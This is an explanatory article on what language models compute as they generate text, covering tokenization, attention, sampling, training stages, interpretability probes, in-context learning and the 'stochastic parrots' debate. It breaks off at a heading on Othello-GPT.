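# What language models compute when they produce a response: the main accounts and their limits

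## How a prompt becomes a response

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions by running such a network many times, adding one piece of text on each run, which is why people often describe them as "just predicting the next word". Engineers wrote this procedure and know it exactly, but they know much less about what happens inside the network on each run. The network's behavior depends on billions of numbers called parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that nobody knows how to pick good values for them in advance, so training starts from random values and adjusts them.

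Different accounts describe that hidden part as statistics over word sequences, advance planning, a continually updated model of the reader, or playing a character. They all concern the same machinery, which a simple prompt can illustrate. Suppose a user types "What is 2 + 2?"

### The prompt as one row of tokens

Before the network receives a question, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks where each message begins and ends and who wrote it. OpenAI (2025) published the layout for its gpt-oss models, two networks whose parameters anyone can download. (Newer models are far stronger, but their makers rarely publish this much about how they work.) In that layout, a marker that opens the message, the word "user" and a marker that starts the content come before the question, and a marker that closes the message comes after it. Then come another opening marker and the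 word "assistant", and the network continues the text from there.

Without the last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying, according to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. The guide also shows that developers can write the first few words of the reply themselves and have the model continue from there. The network processes the user's words and its own reply as one sequence. In a longer conversation, the software sends the earlier exchange again with the new question at the end.

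Networks operate on numbers, so a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most developers build the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string "abcababc". The most common pair is "ab", and replacing it with "d" gives "dcddc". The most common pair is then "dc", and replacing it with "e" gives "ede". The string now has three symbols instead of eight, and the vocabulary has two new entries. On real text, common words become single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces.

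Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts typical vocabularies at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and attributes older models' once-notorious inability to count the r's in "strawberry" to tokenization. The network received numbers for chunks of the word, not for its letters. In the gpt-oss vocabulary, the digit 2 is token 17 and the digit 4 is token 19. These token numbers don't encode the fact that 4 is twice 2, so the network must have learned during training whatever arithmetic it can do.

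### Through the layers

Each token number selects a list of numbers, its embedding, from a table that training has filled in. In the larger gpt-oss model this list has 2,880 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It is the starting value of the residual stream, the list of numbers that the network keeps for each token position and that every layer reads and adds to. The model has 36 layers, and each makes two additions. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at one position as

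$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Since layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, whatever an early layer writes remains available to later ones unless some layer cancels it. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out this way of describing a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, and much of the later work inside models rests on it.

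The first addition comes from attention, which moves information between positions. An attention head computes three short lists at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, by multiplying matching entries and summing. Large sums get large weights, the weights add up to 1, and the head adds up the values in those proportions. In symbols, and leaving out a scaling factor, position $t$ gives position $i$ the weight

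$$\frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_j}}$$

In Barolo's example, the word "bank" starts with the same embedding in "I went to the river bank" and "I deposited money at the bank". Attention heads at that position can bring in information from "river" in the first sentence and from "money" in the second, and by the last layer the two residual streams differ widely. The larger gpt-oss model has 64 heads in each layer. In half of the layers they can attend only to the last 128 tokens, and in the other half to all the text so far.

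The second addition comes from the feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. Feed-forward parts hold most of the parameters, about 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion in the larger gpt-oss model. Like many recent models, it splits them into "experts", 128 per layer, and a small router picks four for each token, so only about 5.1 billion parameters are used for any one token. The routing does not change the picture above because, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out, every expert reads from and writes to the same residual stream.

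In this design, attention is the only operation that carries information from one position to another. If an answer depends on a word far back in the prompt, some chain of attention heads brought information from that word forward, and a researcher can look for that chain. *Sightline* (2026) uses this fact to trace which parts of an input an answer drew on. Hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information between positions by passing a running summary along the text.

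Attention also lets each position use information only from itself and earlier positions. The last position is therefore the only one with access to the entire prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, and the network predicts the next token there.

### From scores to a chosen token

After the final layer, one more learned matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, 201,088 scores in the case of gpt-oss. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the number $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

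$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, raising e to each score gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter.

The software then picks a token, usually by sampling, which means drawing at random according to the probabilities. Before softmax, it may divide all the scores by a setting called the temperature. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, which favors the leading token, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more even.

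| Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most likely next token. This does not guarantee the most likely text overall. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 and its most likely continuation has probability 0.3, while another token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a pair with probability 0.18, although the other pair has probability 0.36. Checking every possible sequence would avoid this mistake, but Baptista and colleagues point out that the number of sequences grows exponentially with length.

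The answer on the screen is thus one sample from a distribution that the network computed, and another sample may read differently. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) uses this to correct the belief that language models must produce a bland average of the internet. Lin says blandness usually comes from choices such as a low temperature and from training that favors generic phrasing.

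The software appends the chosen token to the sequence and runs the network again. It can store what the layers computed at earlier positions, and attention at the new position reads from those results. The stored results follow entirely from the tokens, so they add no information to the text, but reusing them avoids repeating the earlier computation.

For "What is 2 + 2?", OpenAI's guide lists a complete output of 36 tokens. The first 27 are layout markers and a short chain of thought, which is text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. Here it is just a remark that this is simple arithmetic. The next eight tokens make up "2 + 2 = 4.", the only part meant for the user. The last is a marker that makes the software stop. A different stop marker requests a tool, such as a web search. The software then runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence and lets the network continue.

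Some language models, called diffusion models, fill in a whole block of text at once and refine it over several passes. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) describes one with 30 billion parameters. The accounts in the following sections are about models that write one token after another, which are still the most common kind.

### How training sets the parameters

In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the network goes through real text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The score for each prediction is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. In the three-token example, the loss is 0.41 if the next token was the most probable of the three, 1.41 if it was the second most probable and 2.41 if it was the least probable. A separate algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction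 that would have made the correct token more probable, and the process repeats trillions of times.

The loss, averaged over the whole body of text, measures the gap between the network's predicted distribution and the actual next tokens in the data. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) expresses this mathematically. The loss cannot fall to zero because most sentences could continue in more than one way. It also does not measure truth or usefulness, since the network lowers its loss by predicting any false sentence that appears in the training text.

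Pretraining alone does not make an assistant. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, released a copy of their 16-billion-parameter model after every major stage, so the whole sequence is on record:

1. Pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code.
2. Mid-training on about 100 billion further tokens, with more science and worked reasoning.
3. Long-context extension, which raises the length of text the model can handle from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The result is what the developers release as the base model, one that nobody has yet trained to act as an assistant.
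4. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The loss is again cross-entropy, but now on text that shows how an assistant should reply.
5. Preference tuning on pairs of answers, a better and a worse one. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other.
6. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers of its own, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. Liu and colleagues scored how well the model followed instructions, and afterwards trained it to match several teacher models.

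Everything from the fourth stage on counts as post-training, which varies a good deal among developers. Some score answers with a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons, and others check whether a solution is correct. The first stage can also involve more than next-token prediction. During pretraining, Liu and colleagues added a module that predicted one token further ahead and gave its loss a weight of 0.3. The finished model runs without this module.

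### Objective, computation, output and product

Disputes about language models often confuse what developers trained a model to do with what it computes in its layers. Developers train the model to lower a loss on text and later to earn good scores. The loss is lower when the model assigns a high probability to "4" after "2 + 2 =", regardless of how the network arrives at it. One network might have stored the whole phrase, while another might have learned a general way of adding. Their losses on this prompt could be identical, and the networks would behave differently only on sums that the training text never contained.

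A model produces its output in the same form, one token at a time from a probability distribution, whether it has memorized the phrase or worked out the sum. The product built around the model adds a template, hidden instructions, search tools and filters. Lin similarly distinguishes the training objective from the finished system, and cites a test of factual questions called FreshQA. Adding search results to the prompt raised the accuracy of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, on this test by between 32.6% and 49.0%, without changing the model's parameters. When a chat product seems to remember a user from last week, it is often because software has stored some text and put it back into the prompt.

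Post-training changes the same parameters that pretraining set, so in this scheme it belongs with the model rather than the product, though people often describe it as a filter on top of a neutral core. According to Lin, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained to refuse certain political questions, and its official app adds filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite replies. Anyone who downloads the parameters avoids the filters but still gets the trained refusals, unless further training removes them.

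### Probes and interventions

Researchers can rarely tell from the output alone what a network computed, so they also experiment on its internal activity. They use two main kinds of test to look for representations, which are patterns of activity that carry a particular piece of information.

A probe is a small classifier that detects information in a model's internal state. Researchers run many prompts, record the residual stream at some layer and position, label each recording with the property they care about, and train the classifier to predict the label. The probe described in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) computes a weighted sum of the recorded numbers and converts it into a probability. If the probe also succeeds on prompts it was not trained on, the information is present at that layer and position. In *Understanding AI from the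 Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information this way, including sentence length and syntactic categories. A probe can succeed on a pattern that no later layer uses, and Barez, Wu and colleagues caution that researchers still need to think hard about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers remove a representation, add one, or copy activity from the run on one prompt into the run on another, then check whether the output changes.

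A model can represent information without using it to produce a particular answer. Suppose a model answers questions about capital cities, and a probe on its residual stream identifies the country's continent with 97% accuracy. To test whether the model uses the continent to find the city, researchers take the question about France and replace the representation of Europe with that of Asia. The model still answers "Paris" with the same probability. When they replace the representation of France with that of Japan, the answer changes to "Tokyo". Replacing the continent might well change the answer to "Which continent is France in?", so a finding about use applies only to the kind of prompt on which researchers tested it.

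Interventions can also be hard to interpret, especially when they change nothing. Quanta Magazine reports that some models contain several independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing, and that switching off one part has sometimes caused others to take over its function. In the invented case, the model could still have answered "Paris" because it used a second copy of the continent. The unchanged answer would be weak evidence unless the researchers replaced every copy their probes can find, at every layer.

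## 1948 to 2022: from counting words to learning from the prompt

The idea of producing text piece by piece from probabilities is much older than neural language models. The American mathematician Claude Shannon used it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to model the messages a telegraph line carries. When he chose letters by their frequency in English, ignoring their neighbors, he got text like "OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS". Making each letter also depend on the two before it produced pronounceable scraps such as "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT". Choosing whole words, each based on the word before it, produced "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

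Shannon made the last sample with an ordinary book. He opened it at random and copied a word, then opened it at another page and read until he found that word again. He copied the word after it and repeated the process with the new word. This picked each next word about as often as it followed the current one in the book, so he didn't have to compile a table of frequencies. The samples stayed coherent over roughly twice the range that the method took into account. He didn't take the method further because the labor "becomes enormous at the next stage".

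Three years later, Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* measured how well a person can predict text. In one test, the subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a letter, and learned the right answer after each guess. The subject got 89 of 129 letters right, or 69%, and made most of the errors at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another test, where the subject had a hundred letters of preceding text, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

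Shannon estimated from such results that the next letter of literary English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty for someone who knows the previous hundred letters. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.) Predicting from statistics on three-letter groups leaves 3.1 bits. A fluent reader removes more than half of that remaining uncertainty by drawing on vocabulary, idiom, grammar and the sense of the passage.

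### Counting and its limit

An n-gram model turns Shannon's procedure into a table. It predicts the next word from the previous n − 1 words and takes its probabilities from counts. Suppose the whole training text is "the cat sat on the mat and the cat ate the fish". The word "the" occurs four times, and "cat" follows it twice, so a model that looks one word back gives

$$P(\text{cat} \mid \text{the}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{the cat})}{\text{count}(\text{the})} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.5$$

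and gives "mat" and "fish" 0.25 each. A model that looks two words back is more specific. After "ate the" it gives "fish" probability 1, because that pair occurs once and "fish" follows it. It gives "cat" probability 0 there, which is too confident for a single observation, and for "saw the" it has no counts at all.

Engineers handled such gaps with smoothing and backoff. These methods shift some probability to unseen events and blend in estimates from shorter contexts (*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, 2026). If the two-word context "ate the" had a weight of 0.7 and the one-word context "the" had a weight of 0.3, the model would give the next word a probability of 0.775 for "fish", 0.15 for "cat" and 0.075 for "mat".

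Blending does not solve the problem of long contexts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible contexts of ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only one in 10²⁰ made sense, about 10²⁷ would remain. The 7.1 trillion tokens on which Liu and colleagues pretrained their model can contain at most 7.1 trillion of these contexts. Ten tokens is often less than a sentence, so nearly every prompt is new as a whole. A table would have to rely on the prompt's last few words, and any better method has to generalize from text that is similar but not identical.

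Neural networks generalize because they compute every prediction with the same parameters instead of keeping a separate entry for each context. When training raises the probability of "sat" after "the cat", it adjusts matrices that also process "the dog", so if "cat" and "dog" have similar embeddings, the prediction after "the dog" shifts too. Researchers first learned a single vector for each word, then used recurrent networks, which read text in order and keep a running summary, and then transformers.

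Training still scores one token at a time, so it isn't obvious why the output should be coherent over longer stretches. Cao and Vempala (2025) proved a result about this for recurrent networks in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They consider tests that use the next k tokens to distinguish a model's text from real text. Once k reaches four, such a test easily detects a model that predicts each word from only the previous two, because the model's output stops being grammatical.

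The proof works because any test that distinguishes the model's text from real text can also be used to improve the model. Lowering the probability of the continuations that the test flags reduces the next-token loss. If the test flags the model's text more often than real text by a margin α, the loss can fall by at least α²/4k per token. So once a network has reached the lowest loss for its size, and a slightly larger network would barely improve on it, no test of limited size can have a large margin. Cao and Vempala assume that training reaches this lowest loss, which developers cannot guarantee. Their result also concerns prompts drawn from the training distribution, where few documents consist of solved examples followed by an unsolved one.

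### GPT-3 and learning from examples

In 2020 the usual way to get a language model to do a particular task was to train it further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Without any change to its parameters, the model then continued the text. They called this in-context learning.

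To test whether a model could do more than recall answers from its training text, Brown and colleagues made up tasks that were unlikely to be on the web. In one, the model had to recover a word from a string such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It got 8.26% right with only an instruction, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with many. The model's parameters were the same each time, so the improvement came from the prompt.

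In another test, GPT-3 solved 80.2% of three-digit additions. A search of the training text for the 2,000 test problems, each written in two common formats, found only 17 of them. Many of the wrong answers came from errors such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was miscalculating more than recalling answers incorrectly.

These tasks are trivial for current models, but at the time the results surprised people. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, noted that the ability was mostly absent from GPT-2, a predecessor less than a hundredth of the size. Participants in the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that more parameters and more text had been enough to produce it. (Whether such prediction involves any understanding soon became a dispute of its own.)

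Examples sometimes improved GPT-3's score without giving it a new skill. In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Without a sign that the sentence ends there, it will also give probability to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several in a fill-in-the-blank format. The examples seem to have helped by indicating what kind of answer was required, and one was not enough to make that clear. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognizes one from its training.

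### Inferring the hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that a model continues a prompt by recognizing what kind of document it is in, which it learned to do in pretraining. In their example, the prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German", then "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Pretraining teaches this skill because a biography and a recipe continue differently, so a network that can tell them apart predicts both better. Shannon had described such text in 1948 as coming from a "mixed" source, in which chance picks one of several sources at the start and that source produces the entire sequence.

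The prediction is then an average over the tasks that might lie behind the prompt, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each of them:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{task})\; P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

Suppose there are only two candidates. Under task A every line gives a nationality, and under task B a line may give any fact from a biography. They start at even odds. Each example has a likelihood of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, where the nationality is only one of many possible facts. After three examples, Bayes' rule gives

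$$P(A \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8^3}{0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 0.985$$

After one example it would have been 0.8, and after two 0.941. If "Polish" also has probability 0.8 under A and 0.2 under B, the model predicts it with probability 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.2, or about 0.79. No parameter has changed. (Some researchers later applied the same reasoning to post-training.)

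Prompts complicate this account because they don't look like the documents the network learned from. A biography usually goes from name to nationality to occupation, and hardly ever from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Each such jump between examples is improbable under every task and adds noise to the inference. Xie and colleagues proved, for an idealized model that has learned its training distribution exactly, that the inference still succeeds if each example's evidence for the right task outweighs the noise from the jumps. The evidence against each wrong task then grows with every example, and that task's probability shrinks toward zero. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per jump.

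They also trained small networks on artificial text from five hidden "concepts", each with its own rules about what follows what. More and longer examples in the prompt raised accuracy, as the theory predicts. Examples did not help when the training text came from a single concept or when it contained every possible transition at random. The networks also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training. In-context learning in this setting therefore meant choosing among known tasks. Such a choice could explain how GPT-3 removes stray symbols only if the model already had that operation, or parts from which to build it. Xie and colleagues suggest that models might recombine familiar operations such as copying and reordering, but their experiment did not test this.

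### Induction heads

Bayes' rule describes what the output should be, but not which parts of a network produce it. Anthropic researchers found a candidate for such a part in small transformers and named it the induction head. They described it in 2021 in their online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. It uses two attention steps to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

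Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and has now reached "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token.

1. At the position of "Dursley", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and adds to the residual stream the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches positions whose previous token was "Mrs". It finds the position of "Dursley", copies that token's identity forward and raises its score.

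A standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this, because the later head uses the earlier head's output. The procedure does not depend on which tokens are involved, and the heads also work on repeated strings of random tokens, where a table of English word pairs would not help.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, this difference rose sharply from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed during the same period, except in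 one-layer models, which developed neither the heads nor the sharp rise in in-context learning.

During the jump, models became better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Induction heads and in-context learning may emerge together because they share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened on the models. They altered the attention keys so that each could include information from the previous token, which makes the first step of induction unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. When they removed induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this test on their large models, and said that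 the evidence there was only correlational. The jump in in-context learning may instead mark the point when later layers begin to use the results of earlier ones, which could enable several mechanisms at once.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the training time before an induction head appears in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length, so with twice the context, a head takes about four times as long to appear.

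In-context learning does not require attention, however. On the artificial text created by Xie and colleagues, recurrent networks without attention heads also learned from examples in the prompt, and were more accurate than transformers.

### Departures from Bayesian updating

The order of the examples matters in real models, though it cannot matter in the two-task calculation above, where the product of the likelihoods is the same in any order. Xie and colleagues reproduced the effect in their own small transformer, whose accuracy changed by 10% to 40% when they rearranged the same four examples.

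Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a stricter requirement, the martingale property, which applies to data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. When a Bayesian adds imagined data drawn from their own forecast, the forecast must stay the same on average. If a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 and would raise it to 0.7 after another head, it must lower it to 0.45 after a tail, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6. If it lowered it only to 0.5, the average would be 0.62, so tosses generated by the model itself would, on average, raise its probability of heads.

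Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in language models. They also found that the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires, and concluded that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. That conclusion holds for a model that treats the examples as interchangeable draws. It applies less to the theory of Xie and colleagues, in which the pretrained model processes the examples as consecutive parts of one document, where position can matter. But this defense makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can write down the distribution of documents that a real model has learned.

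### Copying and task representations in larger models

The Bayesian account describes a result and the induction-head account describes a mechanism, so both can be true. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* connects both accounts to classical n-gram models. When an induction head spreads its attention over several partial matches, it implements something close to the smoothing used in those models, with counts that come from the prompt. It remains unclear whether larger models do more than this, and in particular whether they represent the task itself.

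Experiments on copying still support the induction-head account. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions on artificial sequences to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, and removing random heads had little effect on any of the models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but in one of them, removing the feed-forward part of the same layer impaired copying more than removing the head did. Barez and colleagues describe the mechanism as more complex in larger models but based on the same principle.

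Learning a task from examples seems to work differently. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples and inserted that average into prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. If this made the correct answer more probable, the head carried information about the task.

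Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt, and the difference grew with model size. Because the two kinds of heads overlap in behavior, Yin and Steinhardt also removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this did about as little harm to accuracy as removing random heads.

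The choice of measure explains much of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues. The term "in-context learning" had covered both predicting better as a text goes on and picking up a task from examples. When it was measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the difference narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, but they saw none change in the other direction. They suggest that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism.

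A head that encodes the task roughly fits the Bayesian account, but it does not show that the model weighs several tasks by their probabilities. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends that account to large models, treating their answers as inference over hidden concepts.

Researchers have used the two accounts to explain the same result on an artificial task. In 2025 Park and colleagues placed sixteen unrelated words on a grid and stepped at random from neighbor to neighbor. They gave the resulting list to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. After enough steps, the model predicted valid neighbors, and its representations of the words took on the shape of the grid. Park and colleagues interpreted this as the model inferring a hidden structure. Arditi argued in 2026 that induction heads would suffice, since any word that followed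 a given word earlier in the list is one of its neighbors.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same words. With an even mixture, the same model's activity contained both shapes in separate directions. They would expect copying alone to produce a single blend. They then ran the model on a ring walk and replaced its activity at the last position with activity from a grid walk that ended on the same word. In late layers, this shifted the model's preference almost entirely to that word's neighbors on the grid. Adding one averaged "grid minus ring" direction produced about 45% of this shift, while random directions of equal size had almost no effect. They conclude that the model uses copying and a representation of the structure in parallel.

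Some of this evidence is weaker than the conclusion. The replacement made the model favor even grid links that had never occurred in the ring walk, but the inserted activity came from a long grid walk, so it could already have contained links picked up by copying. One score also fails to support the conclusion, because it should fall as linked words move closer together but rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, a change smaller than the stated margin of 0.076. The averaged direction is better evidence because it came from separate prompts and carried no copy of any particular walk. It shifted the general preference for grid or ring much more easily than the preference for individual links missing from the prompt, as expected if the model still relied on copying for the details.

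## 2020 to 2026: the dispute over "just predicting the next word"

In *Climbing towards NLU*, published the same year as GPT-3, the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They use "form" for whatever people can observe of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning links form to something outside language, and they define it as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding e means working out i. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window, but a body of text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system could not learn the pairs from text alone.

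They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot visit the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. Small talk goes well, since the replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience with it, the octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It answers "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that after similar messages. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot help.

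Bender and Koller put a similar plea to GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks, so the story was a poor forecast of what models could do. Bender and Koller had reasoned that the octopus would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep thinking of new things to say. But a model can predict well without memorizing every pair. People have written at length about how ropes, sticks and bears behave, and a model that captured those regularities could put together an answer to an emergency nobody had described. It still wouldn't know what "bear" means under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, which requires a link to something outside language.

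The argument also applies to fewer systems than people often assume. Bender and Koller imagined a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. Colleagues objected that real code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. They made a similar concession about text paired with photographs. Their thesis applies most directly to a base model trained on text alone, though even that text contains unit tests. It doesn't describe current chat models, because post-training now scores their answers and many also train on images.

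### Stochastic parrots

The slogan "stochastic parrots" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mainly about whether language models had become too big. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cited an estimate that one training procedure, including an automated search for the best network design, emitted 284 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tons a year for an average person. They argued that text from the web overrepresents the views of dominant groups however much of it developers collect, and that collections of that size are impossible to document properly. They also warned about fluent text for which nobody is accountable, giving the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation system turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Their recommendations included weighing the costs before training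 and collecting only as much data as developers can document.

The parrot appears in their explanation of why readers take machine text as meaningful. Readers form an idea of a text's author and of what the author wants to say, even when there is no author. Bender and colleagues describe a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how such forms combine in its training data, without reference to meaning. They write that the text has no basis in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, and could not have one because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

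That last step infers what a model contains from what it was trained on, and most of the later dispute is about whether that inference is sound. The rest of their case does not depend on it, since a mistranslation can lead to an arrest whatever the system computed. Lin similarly argues that the slogan began as shorthand for a broad critique and became a general theory of language models once people used it without the rest of the critique.

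### Four claims in one slogan

Someone who says a model is "just predicting the next word" may be talking about its training, its output, its internal computation or its abilities.

| Subject | Claim | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers trained the model to predict the next token | True of pretraining, but later stages use other scores |
| Output | The model gives probabilities for one token at a time | True of most current models |
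| Computation | Inside, the model only combines statistics about words | Experiments on internal activity |
| Abilities | The model cannot do tasks that require understanding | Tests on those tasks |

The form of the output excludes almost nothing. The probability of any document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

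Cao and Vempala point out that this holds for every distribution over documents. It therefore holds for a distribution that contains only correct proofs, and a system that matched its next-token probabilities exactly would write only correct proofs, one token at a time. (People also type one character after another.)

Sometimes computing those probabilities takes too much work. Cao and Vempala give the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can easily generate true sentences of this kind by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model continuing the prompt starts with the product and must find the factors, which computer scientists believe is infeasible for large enough numbers. The difficulty comes from the order in which the information arrives, and a system of any other design would face it too if given the product first.

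The training objective also does not determine how a model computes its answer, as the example of "2 + 2 =" showed, but it does make some errors more likely. Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* lists a tendency to prefer probable continuations to accurate ones, and worse performance on rare or counterfactual tasks.

A model that succeeds on inputs absent from its training data is not looking up stored answers. But many other procedures could produce the same success, so researchers had to examine the model's internals. They needed a case in which they already knew what an accurate internal representation would contain, and a board game provides one.

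### Othello-GPT

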